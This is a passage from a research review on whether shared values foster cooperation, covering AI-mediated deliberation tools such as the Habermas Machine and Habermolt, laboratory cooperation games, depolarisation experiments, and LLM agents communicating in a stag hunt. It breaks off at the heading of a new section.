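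The reply about common ground is only partly convincing. A machine could be built to map disagreements, but DeepMind trained this one to write statements that people endorse, and people may well endorse a vague statement more than a frank account of their conflict. On trust, the critics have identified a real gap. The weekend in Dallas made people feel noticeably warmer towards their opponents, and there is no comparable figure for the Habermas Machine. Warmth could matter a great deal if people later have to make sacrifices to keep an agreement. However, neither experiment tested that, so the critics haven't shown that personal contact is necessary.

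The 2026 paper also raises a problem that neither side has solved. The machine relies on people being honest about their opinions. Once real decisions depend on its statements, a participant could exaggerate a view to move the text toward their own position.

Zaghouani proposes a design that would meet some of the objections. Each statement would include a line naming the remaining value conflicts. Participants could see which contributions lay behind each clause, and could challenge a clause that misrepresented them. The system would check whether a contribution had influenced a clause by deleting the contribution, rewriting the clause and seeing what changed. It would choose between statements based on how well each one covers the different groups' views and whether it leaves out important criticisms, as well as how many people would endorse it. Zaghouani has not tested the design with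 participants.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran parts of it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. Respondents were judging the idea and hadn't seen anything written by an AI, so a good experience might change some minds. But if sceptics stay away, even a carefully drawn random sample will include too few of them.

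### When AI agents deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to write opinions and read statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that removes most of this work by giving each user an AI representative. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions by itself at regular intervals, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, and ranks statements that it and other agents have proposed. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from these rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

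When the paper was written, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.75. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average was 0.65, though this figure comes from only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working alone began their opinions with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

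This is a serious problem for finding shared values, because some of the agreement may come from the language models rather than the people they represent. Users could catch such mistakes, but of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. They conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and saying something a policymaker could act on. Habermolt's own method did best at representing everyone, while a single language model instructed to be specific did best at giving policymakers something to act on. The evidence for the trade-off is thin, because other AI models judged the statements and disagreed. When asked which statement better represented an agent's views, one judge chose the specific statement over an ordinary summary in 26 per cent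 of clear-cut comparisons, and the other did so in 87 per cent.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that creates a set of AI characters with different backgrounds and ethical outlooks and has them debate a policy. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a character that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. The system then works out which proposals survive. It doesn't require the characters to reach a consensus. If they can't agree, it reports the disagreement as a result, along with the reasons for each position and how each proposal looks under several value systems. A minister might find this more useful than a vague compromise.

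However, no real people take part in these debates, and the paper gives no results on how closely the characters match the people they represent. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the debates as public consultations. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares real discussions with re-enactments by language models. The models agreed more than the people had on a logic puzzle with a right answer, but changed their opinions less when discussing the ethics of using AI to hire staff. The ethics comparison involved only 20 people, but if the pattern holds, simulated debates could exaggerate agreement on some questions and disagreement on others.

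## Laboratory games with like-minded partners and with discussion

Economists and psychologists test whether people will give something up to cooperate by paying them according to their choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Few of these experiments test the effect of shared values directly. Most test related factors, such as whether partners seem similar, agree on a moral question or have talked beforehand.

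### Partners who seem similar

Fischer and Savranevski tested their similarity rule on 504 students. Pairs of strangers sat side by side, separated by a small curtain, and guessed whether each of twelve symbol sequences recorded a basketball player's shots or coin tosses. They could see each other's last six guesses. They then went to separate cubicles and played a single game for money. After choosing, but before learning the result, each player rated how similar the other's thinking was to their own.

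In the prisoner's dilemma, 64.5 per cent of the players who put their partner in the top half of the scale had cooperated, compared with 46.8 per cent of the rest. The gap was 26 percentage points in chicken, a game modelled on two drivers heading for each other, and 17 points in a game where players wanted to coordinate but disagreed about how.

The researchers assigned the payoffs at random, but they measured similarity without manipulating it. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 73.6 per cent when mutual defection paid 4 and 43.5 per cent when it paid 12. Their rule predicts this, but so would almost any theory of cooperation. The link between similarity and cooperation is a correlation, and it is hard to interpret because players rated their partner's similarity after choosing whether to cooperate. Those who had cooperated may have rated their partner as similar because they hoped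 the partner had cooperated too.

In *The ABC of society*, Koch, Dorrough and colleagues (2020) looked at similarity between social groups. They recruited 583 Americans who identified with one or more of 30 groups, including Muslims, parents, conservatives and hippies. Each person played 30 games, one with a member of each group, and knew only the partner's group. In every game, each player had a dollar and could send the other any part of it in ten-cent steps. The researchers doubled whatever a player sent, and later paid out one game chosen at random.

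Players sent an average of 53 cents to members of their own groups and 43 cents to others. Controlling for shared membership, they also sent more to groups whose beliefs they saw as close to their own on a 100-point scale from traditional to progressive. A group that seemed 50 points closer received about 9 cents more. The same difference in perceived wealth and status added only about 2.5 cents.

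It didn't seem to matter much whether both players could see the similarity. For example, a deeply conservative player who appears in the game as "a parent" may feel close to a religious partner, who has no way of knowing she is conservative. Koch and colleagues found that this hidden similarity accounted for 3.4 per cent of the variation in transfers, while similarity between the two displayed groups accounted for 2.3 per cent. Players apparently acted on their own sense of who was like them, without working out what the partner could tell. Both percentages are small, so similarity left most of the variation unexplained.

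Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived similarity but didn't manipulate it. People might simply give more to groups they like and also see those groups as similar to themselves.

In a related study, *Similarity Predicts Cross-National Social Preferences*, Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues (2021) asked 2,889 people in ten countries to divide money between themselves and somebody from another country. The other person had no decision to make, so participants couldn't be hoping for cooperation in return, and their choices show how much weight they gave to that person's payoff. They were more generous towards people from nations they saw as similar to their own in status, beliefs and warmth, but the relationship was weak, equivalent to a correlation of 0.11. For perceived similarity in cultural values, such as individualism, it was 0.03 and not statistically significant.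 About 9 per cent of German participants gave up money to make an American lose more, while 2 per cent did this to a Swede.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, came closer to assigning similarity at random. Their 930 North American participants played trust games, in which a player decides how many of ten credits to send to a partner, the credits triple, and the partner decides how many to return. Before each of eight games, players read about a doctor who could divert gas from a room full of patients into a room holding one soldier. They also learned whether their partner approved of diverting the gas. Players who approved sent about 2.7 more credits to a partner who also approved than to one who didn't. Players who disapproved sent about 1.5 more to a partner who also disapproved than to one who approved.

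The researchers chose each partner's answer, so they also decided whether a player with settled views would agree with their partner. This makes the study much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. But players gave their own answer only after deciding how much to send, and that decision may have influenced the answer. The partners weren't real, and nobody could earn more than 20 cents from the games.

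### Groups that know they are like-minded

Similarity may matter mainly as a hint that a partner will cooperate. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, gave players more direct evidence of whether their partners would cooperate, using a group social dilemma called a public goods game. Each of three players has 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.6 tokens to each player, so contributing a token earns the group 1.8 but leaves the contributor 0.4 worse off. Each player ends up with 36 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes, while a free rider whose two partners contribute everything gets 44.

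Students at the University of St. Gallen first played this game once, without learning the result or knowing what would come next. The researchers then ranked them by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They explained the ranking and showed each student what their new partners had contributed. Each group then played ten rounds, while other students played ten rounds in random groups. These are the average contributions per round, out of 20.

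| | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The comparison in the top row is demanding because the researchers sorted their best cooperators in advance, but picked the best random groups afterwards, by how much those groups had actually contributed. The sorted cooperators still gave 4.3 tokens more.

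The middle row may be more informative about awareness. People in the middle groups had contributed 10.1 tokens in the one-off game and started the ten rounds at about the same level as the middle random groups, but then gave more. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these people were willing to cooperate but had been afraid of free riders, and could relax once they knew that the ranking had removed the worst ones. Conditional cooperators would behave this way, though the researchers call the explanation speculative.

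The bottom groups were like-minded too, since their members had contributed an average of only 0.8 tokens. They gave about 8 tokens per round, although the researchers had expected almost nothing. This was somewhat more than the least cooperative random groups gave, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Members may have realised that there was nobody to exploit, so they could earn more only by cooperating with each other. Or they may have taken some of their partners for cautious cooperators who were worth encouraging. Their cooperation had collapsed by the last round, when there were no later rounds in which to benefit from it, whereas the median contribution in the top groups was still 20 tokens.

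In another version, players could punish a partner by paying 1 token to take 3 away from them. This option raised the average contribution in random groups from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens. The top sorted groups hardly punished when they could. Without the option, they contributed as much as the best random groups did with it, and they avoided the cost of punishing. The bottom sorted groups punished a great deal but still contributed only 8.8 tokens, compared with 14.1 in the least cooperative random groups with punishment.

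Gächter and Thöni matched people by how much they were willing to contribute, which isn't the same as what they value. If Maria learns that Tom spent an hour clearing litter last week, she has good evidence about what he'll do next week. Knowing that he loves the park would be much weaker evidence, because many people love parks but leave the litter to others.

### Having cooperative partners and knowing it

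Members of the sorted groups, unlike those of the random groups, were alike and knew it. Gächter and Thöni point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of being alike from the effect of knowing it, and that earlier studies suggest sorting can raise cooperation even when players don't know about it. Knowledge without sorting seems to have had little effect. In some of the random groups, players saw what their new partners had contributed in the one-off game, and these groups gave about as much as random groups without this information.

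Gächter (2007) argued that conditional cooperators should be able to keep cooperation high if they know that the others in their group are cooperators. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple*, tested separately the effects of a group's mix of types and of players' knowledge of that mix. Selfish players reduced cooperation by giving less themselves and by causing conditional cooperators to give less, and the second effect grew with the number of selfish players. But the results didn't depend on whether players knew the mix.

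An early draft of the same study, *One Bad Apple* (2009), concluded instead that information mattered as well as composition. In the experiment it describes, participants stated on a separate day how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by their partners. The researchers classed people who always gave nothing or almost nothing as selfish, and people who gave more when others gave more as conditional cooperators. They put 102 of these people into groups of three for 15 rounds. Half of the groups were to learn the mix of types among their members, while members of the other half learned only their own type. Everyone also played one round with a different group before receiving any of this information.

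| Group of three | Knew the mix: before | Knew the mix: after | Didn't know: before | Didn't know: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three selfish | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Two selfish, one cooperator | 3.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| One selfish, two cooperators | 10.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Three cooperators | 13.8 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The figures are average contributions out of 20 tokens in the practice round and in the first round after the announcement. In the bottom row, cooperators who knew they were among cooperators gave 16.0 after the announcement, and those who didn't know gave 9.5. The draft takes this significant difference as a sign that cooperators need to know there are "no bad apples" in their group. But two-thirds of the gap already existed in the practice round, when the cooperators who would later learn the mix gave 4.3 tokens more than the others. This was presumably by chance,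 since only nine people were in cooperator groups that knew the mix. Their increase of 2.2 tokens after the announcement was not statistically significant.

Learning that a group included selfish members had no clear effect either. Contributions fell slightly when two cooperators learned that their third member was selfish, and rose when a lone cooperator and two selfish players learned who they were with. None of these groups differed significantly from similar groups that didn't know. With 9 to 18 people in each comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, selfish members seem to have harmed cooperation mostly through their behavior, which their partners would have discovered anyway.

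Knowing the mix made players' contributions follow their expectations more closely, according to the draft. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that these players were more confident in their guesses about one another. This could help or hurt cooperation, depending on what the players expected.

Contributions also declined over time in groups made up entirely of cooperators. The draft attributes this to players reacting more strongly to disappointment than to pleasant surprises. Players cut their next contribution by about 0.07 tokens when partners gave a token less than expected, and raised it by about 0.05 tokens when partners gave a token more. The difference between these estimates is too small to explain much of the decline.

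Some economists doubt that conditional cooperation explains such declines at all. They think many players are confused at first and contribute less as they learn that giving nothing pays best. Gächter and Thöni answer that confusion wouldn't make a group's composition matter so much, and their players had to pass a test on the rules before starting. But a later experiment with 616 people at a Swiss university supports the learning explanation. Contributions declined more when players saw information about their payoffs, while information about what others had done made little difference.

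### Talking before choosing

Letting people talk before they choose is one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation in the laboratory. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that communication was the strongest and most consistent predictor of cooperation. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, which was larger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages. This difference may partly explain why written promises had so little effect in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

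Researchers have disagreed for decades about why discussion increases cooperation. One explanation is that talking makes people feel that they belong to a group, so they start to care about the group's earnings as well as their own. Another is that people promise to cooperate during the discussion and then feel bound by their promises. If the feeling of belonging is what matters, discovering common values could produce it without any discussion of the game. But if cooperation depends on promises, people could learn each other's values and still defect because nobody had promised anything.

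Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested the two accounts against each other by varying how much a member's cooperation would help the group. People who cooperate because they care about the group should cooperate less when it hardly helps, whereas people who gave their word have a reason to keep it either way. Discussion increased cooperation even when cooperating did the group little good, which favours the explanation based on promises.

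John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes reported in 1988 that promises were associated with more cooperation only in groups where every member had promised. A conditional cooperator might well behave this way, since one member who hasn't promised is enough to make her doubt that everyone will cooperate. But groups in which everyone promises may be more cooperative to begin with, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the promises caused the cooperation.

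Promises can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Encouraging cooperation* (2008), participants discussed something unrelated before they played a prisoner's dilemma, so they had no occasion to make promises about the game. Simply dividing people into arbitrary groups created some solidarity but had relatively weak effects. Cooperation increased when the discussion was about a separate task that required coordination and had something at stake. The researchers think the task made people think of cooperative norms, which then carried over to the dilemma.

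Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also argues that communication works by activating social norms, not by strengthening group identity. This account can cover promises, because keeping one's word is itself a norm. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005), in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, explored another possibility, that discussion builds a consensus about what to do. They had groups of six make an explicit joint decision about the choice each member would then face individually.

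The evidence therefore points more towards promises and norms, which concern what people will do or ought to do, as the reason discussion works. It gives little support to awareness of shared values as the reason. Shared values could still contribute indirectly. Neighbours who discover that they all love the park may find it easier to promise an hour's work each, and may trust one another's promises more. But the experiments compared discussion with silence, or one kind of discussion with another, and didn't isolate the effect of learning that others care about the same thing.

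A better test would randomly assign groups to learn that they share a value relevant to the game, to get a chance to exchange promises, both, or neither. If shared values work mainly by encouraging promises, learning about them should have little effect in groups that can't make promises.

### Private news and public announcements

In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people distinguish common knowledge from weaker kinds of knowledge. Participants played a stag hunt, in which they could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger profit that they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More people chose to work with their partner when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both players than when a messenger carried the news or each player learned it privately. The results fit Chwe's account of common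 knowledge.

Public announcements can also help in public goods games, even though each player earns more by free riding no matter what the others do. In one experiment, each generation of players left advice for the next. When all the new players could see the advice and the experimenter also read it aloud, contributions were high and free riding was less common. Most of the advice urged people to contribute a lot, and hearing it made players more optimistic about what the others would give.

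The players in that experiment learned what their predecessors recommended, not what their own group valued. Reading the advice aloud may also have suggested that the experimenter agreed with it. Researchers could measure how much common knowledge of a shared value adds by telling every player in a public goods game that the group shares the value, privately in some groups and aloud in others, and comparing contributions.

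## Correcting false beliefs about what other groups value

Democrats and Republicans in the United States tend to overestimate how far the other party's values are from their own. Someone who expects her opponents to reject everything she cares about has little reason to trust them or look for a compromise. It is easy to tell people what the other party actually values, and researchers have tried many ways of doing it.

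A correction changes what people do only if the listener believes it, it changes how she expects her opponents to behave, and that change is large enough to affect her choice. When Maria needed to be two-thirds sure that Tom would help in the park, she would still have stayed at home if her estimate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

### Where people see disagreement

In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006) asked 199 students with strong opinions on abortion to rate their own support for four values and guess how a typical opponent would rate them. The students who opposed legal abortion cared most about human life and a moral code of sexual conduct, while those who supported it cared most about women's reproductive freedom and freedom from government interference.

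Both sides of the abortion debate exaggerated their disagreement, especially over the values that mattered most to their own side. Opponents of abortion underestimated how much pro-choice people valued human life and a moral code, but were more accurate about the values pro-choice people cared about most. In a follow-up, 361 members of pro-choice organisations perceived even more disagreement over pro-choice values than the pro-choice students had, although the members had probably heard far more of their opponents' arguments.

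However, pro-choice students really did support the pro-choice values far more than pro-life students did, by 1.68 standard deviations. An accurate correction would have made the disagreement look smaller without making it disappear.

### Charts that show the overlap

Charts can exaggerate differences too. Suppose Democrats average 4.6 and Republicans 4.4 on a six-point measure of how much they value helping others. On a bar chart whose axis runs only from 4.3 to 4.7, the Democrats' bar is three times as tall as the Republicans'.

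Wolf and Hanel (2024), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Fundamental Differences Between U.S. Republicans and Democrats*, tested a chart that shows the distribution of each party's answers as a curve. The data came from a survey of 1,016 liberals and 1,022 conservatives, whom they relabelled as Democrats and Republicans because ideology and party identity are closely correlated. The median overlap between the curves was 90.9 per cent.

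The 90.9 per cent figure means that someone's score on a typical value is a poor guide to their party, not that 90.9 per cent of people agree. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, a random member of the higher-scoring party will outscore a random member of the other about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the parties were identical. People within each party may still disagree a great deal.

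In three experiments with 2,529 US participants, Wolf and Hanel showed some people the overlapping curves for three values and others a bar chart with a cropped axis. A third group saw no chart in the first two experiments and a bar chart with a full axis in the third. The table gives the effect of seeing the curves instead of each alternative, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

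| Outcome | Experiment 1: no chart | Experiment 2: no chart | Experiment 3: cropped bars | Experiment 3: full bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the parties as similar | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Seeing potential for agreement or compromise | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Hope in written comments | not measured | not measured | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Hope on a rating scale | not measured | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |

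The curves had a large effect on how similar the parties seemed, and a slightly larger one when the question was specifically about values (effect sizes of 1.16 and 0.90 in the first two experiments). People who saw cropped bars answered much like people who saw nothing, which suggests that most Americans already exaggerate the gap between the parties.

The effects on compromise were smaller. Participants also judged whether the two parties could compromise, not whether they would do so themselves. In the third experiment, the curves did no better on this measure than a bar chart with a full axis, so such a chart may be enough.

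The results on hope are harder to interpret. Raters who didn't know which chart participants had seen found more hope in the comments of those who saw the curves, but the curves made no significant difference to how participants rated their own hope. Wolf and Hanel suggest that a direct question may remind people of other reasons for hope or despair. In the first two experiments, where the curves also did better than cropped bars, participants wrote their reactions to the chart, so their comments may reflect a cheerful reaction to it rather than a more hopeful view of the country. In the third, participants were asked directly about the future, and the curves still affected their comments.

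Effects on hostility were mixed. In the first experiment, people who saw the curves favoured their own party about 10 points less than people who saw no chart. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but its table is clear.) In the second experiment, the difference was not significant, but people who saw the curves were slightly more motivated to talk to a supporter of the other party than people who saw no chart. That result measures stated willingness, and everything else the experiments measured was an attitude or an expectation.

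### One opponent with ordinary morals

Many partisans also doubt that their opponents have basic morals. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 9 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans called cheating on a spouse acceptable. But 38 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of Republicans thought the average member of the other party would say the same.

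In several experiments, the researchers introduced participants to a political opponent and told half of them that this person condemned six obvious wrongs, such as child pornography. In a pilot study, 80 per cent of people said this information wouldn't change how they judged somebody.

Reading about a political opponent's morals did change how participants behaved. In two experiments, they expected to solve puzzles in a team with the opponent and could ask for a different teammate. In the first, 26 per cent of those who knew only about the opponent's politics asked to switch, compared with 12 per cent of those who had read about the opponent's morals. In the second, larger experiment, the figures were 17 and 10 per cent, and 6 per cent of those paired with a political ally asked to switch. Another experiment offered people information from an organisation that brings the parties together.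 Sign-ups rose from 45 to 57 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant, but a later analysis that added a similar study found a significant increase.

These choices are behaviour, but participants gave up very little by making them. Participants who had read about the opponent's morals also expected that person to solve more puzzles, so keeping them as a teammate may even have seemed the better way to win.

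Information about one opponent also reduced dehumanisation (seeing people as less than fully human) of her whole party, even when participants learned only that she condemned a single wrong. Participants who learned that she condemned all six wrongs estimated that 9 per cent of her party accepted such wrongs, compared with 15 per cent in the group without this information. Learning about only one didn't significantly change that estimate or the number of people who asked for a new partner.

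Some of the benefit may come from learning anything pleasant about a stranger. Puryear and colleagues told another group of participants that their opponent enjoyed popular activities such as listening to music. This reduced dehumanisation of the opponent by nearly three-quarters as much as the moral information did.

### Gun owners who misjudge other gun owners

People can be wrong about their own group too. Most American gun owners support universal background checks, but they underestimate how many other owners do. In *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation*, Susmann, Dixon and colleagues (2022) gave some owners polling figures showing that most owners and most non-owners support background checks and waiting periods. A comparison group saw only the figures for non-owners.

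The correction raised owners' estimates of support among other owners by about 20 percentage points. It also led them to see owners and non-owners as more alike, by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to campaign and protest for the policies and to support organisations that promote them. In the first experiment, with 195 owners, the correction had no effect on willingness. In the second, with 696, it had a small effect, which remained significant when the researchers combined the data from both experiments.

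This is weak evidence of cooperation between gun owners and non-owners. The correction raised owners' willingness to work with other owners about as much as their willingness to work with non-owners, so it may just have made them more eager to promote the policies. The experiments included only gun owners and measured stated willingness, not behaviour.

The same four researchers had already measured behaviour in *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* (2020). Accurate information made both gun owners and non-owners slightly more likely to express support for gun safety policies. But it had no detectable effect on whether people took a sticker, signed a petition or donated money.

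### Twenty-five treatments in one experiment

In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans (*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, 2024). They measured animosity on a 100-point scale that combined feelings about the other party with a real decision about how to divide 50 cents with one of its supporters. Six of the treatments stressed common ground.

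| Treatment | What participants learned | Fall in animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted majority | Most people in both parties are tired of polarisation | 10.2 points |
| National identity | Both parties share an American identity that includes support for democracy | 9.2 |
| Moral similarities | Everyone has the same six moral foundations but applies them differently | 5.1 |
| Policy overlap | The parties' views on eight policies overlap a great deal | 3.4 |
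| Policy chatbot | How far apart the parties really are, after guessing | 3.3 |
| Economic interests | Most Americans have common interests, and the superrich are their common enemy | under 2 |

The two treatments about a shared identity worked much better than those about shared opinions or interests. The one about shared morals, the closest to shared values, was about as effective as the average of the 25 treatments. The most effective treatment, at 10.5 points, was a video of British people who got on well despite disagreeing about politics. People can therefore become less hostile without discovering that they agree.

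The exhausted-majority treatment reduced hostility but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices by the participant's own party, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. That support fell most, by 5.8 points, when a factual correction showed people how few of their opponents favoured undemocratic practices. Conditional cooperators would react this way, since they are more willing to follow the rules if they expect the other side to do so. However, a different correction, about whether opponents would welcome disasters that helped them win, increased support for undemocratic practices.

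The division of the 50 cents measured how much money participants would give up for an opponent. Without any treatment, they gave 17.6 cents on average, and the average treatment added 2.2 cents. Treatments that improved feelings more also tended to increase giving more. But the opponent had no decision to make, so the task measured generosity, not whether people will rely on an opponent to cooperate.

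*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested that with the most successful video. In the study's game, the first player can keep $2.50 or pass it to the second. If the first player passes it, the second decides whether the first gets $3.75 or nothing. The video made participants like their opponents slightly more. The share who trusted an opponent with the money was 55 per cent without the video and 59 per cent with it, which wasn't a significant increase. The share who would leave a trusting opponent with nothing fell from 28.5 to 21.9 per cent, but letting the opponent have the $3.75 cost participants nothing.

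### Hidden agreement in Saudi Arabia

The experiment in Riyadh found a clearer effect. When Bursztyn and colleagues told husbands how many other men supported women working outside the home, more of the husbands gave up a gift card to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The husbands also later reported more job applications by their wives.

The men were in a good position to act on what they learned. Most already supported women working, and fear of what other men would think had probably held some of them back. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the men had misjudged even their own neighbours. Under the custom of guardianship, a husband typically had the final say on whether his wife worked, so he could act without waiting for anyone else to change. A Democrat who learns that Republicans share her values usually has no such decision to make, and she probably wasn't holding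 back for fear of what Republicans would think.

Gun owners were also wrong about their own group, but giving people accurate information didn't lead them to sign petitions or donate. This may be because a single signature hardly affects the law, whereas signing up for the job service could directly help a man's wife.

In a second experiment, with a local company that was recruiting, Bursztyn and colleagues also told some women how much support there really was. This led women to switch away from a temporary job they could do at home.

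Neither experiment tested cooperation between groups. A husband who gave up the gift card did so for his own household, not for the other men in the room. People who agree that women should be allowed to work may also disagree about the details. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a seminar abstract about a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, reports that the students also underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's jobs affect their families.

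### How long the effects last

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of their participants again about two weeks later. Six of the ten treatments they retested for animosity still had a significant effect, but on average only about a third of the original reduction remained. For the treatments' effect on support for undemocratic practices, 7 per cent of the original reduction remained.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments produced an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, the researchers consider real dialogue the most effective approach, though it is difficult to provide on a large scale.

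People's beliefs about their opponents may be unstable. According to Phys.org's *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024), Westwood and colleagues surveyed 9,810 American partisans and found that individuals' estimates of how many opponents supported violence or undemocratic practices varied greatly over time, especially compared with their other answers. If people change their estimates this often without being corrected, the effect of a single correction is unlikely to last.

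One way around this problem may be to correct beliefs just before people make a decision, rather than through general education. In the Saudi experiment, the men signed their wives up during the session, so the service could help the women find work even if the men later forgot the number.

### Answers meant to please the researcher

Participants can often guess what a study is about. When people are asked how similar the parties are just after seeing two nearly identical curves, they know which answer the chart supports. Such guessing could inflate Wolf and Hanel's largest effects. It is less likely to explain the hopeful comments, since participants could easily have reported the same hope on the rating scale and didn't.

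Even before any correction, people may say terrible things about their opponents to express dislike, without quite believing them. Puryear and colleagues tested this by offering half the participants in one survey 50 cents for accurate estimates. The payment didn't significantly lower participants' estimates of how many opponents accept obvious wrongs, which suggests that most participants believed their answers, though the bonus was small.

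Real choices reduce both problems but don't eliminate them. A participant might give an opponent an extra 2 cents to please the researcher. The men in Riyadh gave up something more valuable, so politeness is a less convincing explanation there, but the men themselves later reported on their wives' applications.

### When opponents really are different

People who are pessimistic about their political opponents are sometimes partly right. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also ran a game in which the second player could either split the money, giving each player $3.75, or keep $11 and leave the first player with nothing. Participants expected 25 per cent of their political opponents to split it, but 46.5 per cent did, compared with 66.5 per cent when the first player belonged to their own party.

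Participants were therefore too pessimistic about their opponents, but right that opponents would treat them worse than allies would. Knowing the true figure of 46.5 per cent wouldn't have persuaded a player who cared only about money to give up the $2.50, because doing so pays off only if the chance of getting $3.75 back is at least two-thirds.

When people who kept everything from an opponent rated what they should do, their most common answer was that they should definitely keep it, so the problem wasn't only a mistake about facts. Even if they learned that the opponent shares most of their values, they might still think that a supporter of the wrong party doesn't deserve fair treatment.

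People who share a value can also support opposite policies, like the two who both appealed to the good of the community but disagreed about a polluting factory. Wolf and Hanel suggest that future corrections should cover how each side puts its values into practice. Such corrections would be more informative, but they might reveal more disagreement.

*Misperceptions and intergroup cooperation*, a trial registered by Gately and Jiang-Wang (2026), should provide a more direct test. They plan to recruit at least 2,160 people and sort them by whether they love or hate Donald Trump. Each participant will decide how many tokens to put into an account shared with someone from their own camp, and how many into one shared with someone from the other camp. If the researchers find false beliefs about the two camps' feelings, attitudes or personal norms, they will correct one kind of belief at a time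 and have people make both decisions again. The trial is due to run until September 2027, and its registration, last updated in June 2026, contains no results.

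## AI agents that exchange messages or share a constitution

Suppose Maria and Tom each have an AI agent that manages their calendar, and the two agents try to arrange a morning to clear litter. Maria's agent could state an intention by telling Tom's agent that Maria will be in the park at ten on Saturday, or disclose a value by saying that she cares about the park. Or the council could give both agents the same rule, such as booking an hour whenever the bins overflow.

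Studies of LLM agents (large language models that make decisions in a game or another environment) often don't distinguish between stated intentions, disclosed values and shared rules. Researchers have tested stated intentions many times but have barely tested disclosed values, and the closest study collected ratings instead of choices that required giving something up. Researchers have also given whole groups of agents the same rules, but have not checked whether it matters that the rules are the same.

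### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four agents played a stag hunt. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points. If any agent chose the hare, those that chose the stag earned nothing and those that chose the hare earned 3 points each. In some games, each agent could first send the others a single word, which did not commit it to a choice.

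In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when the models exchanged messages. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. These are 2024 models, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

An agent in this game should hunt the stag if it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will. If it judges each of them separately, it has to be about 67 per cent sure of each one. The single word "stag" was apparently enough to get the agents over that threshold, and it appeared in 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou report that "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, which they attribute to those words not naming an action.

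The messages can't have worked by revealing a shared value. Every agent's prompt contained the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its own score, so it was already clear that all four would do best by hunting the stag together. The game also made it easy for non-binding messages to work, since an agent that planned to hunt hares had nothing to gain by announcing "stag".

### One liar in the group

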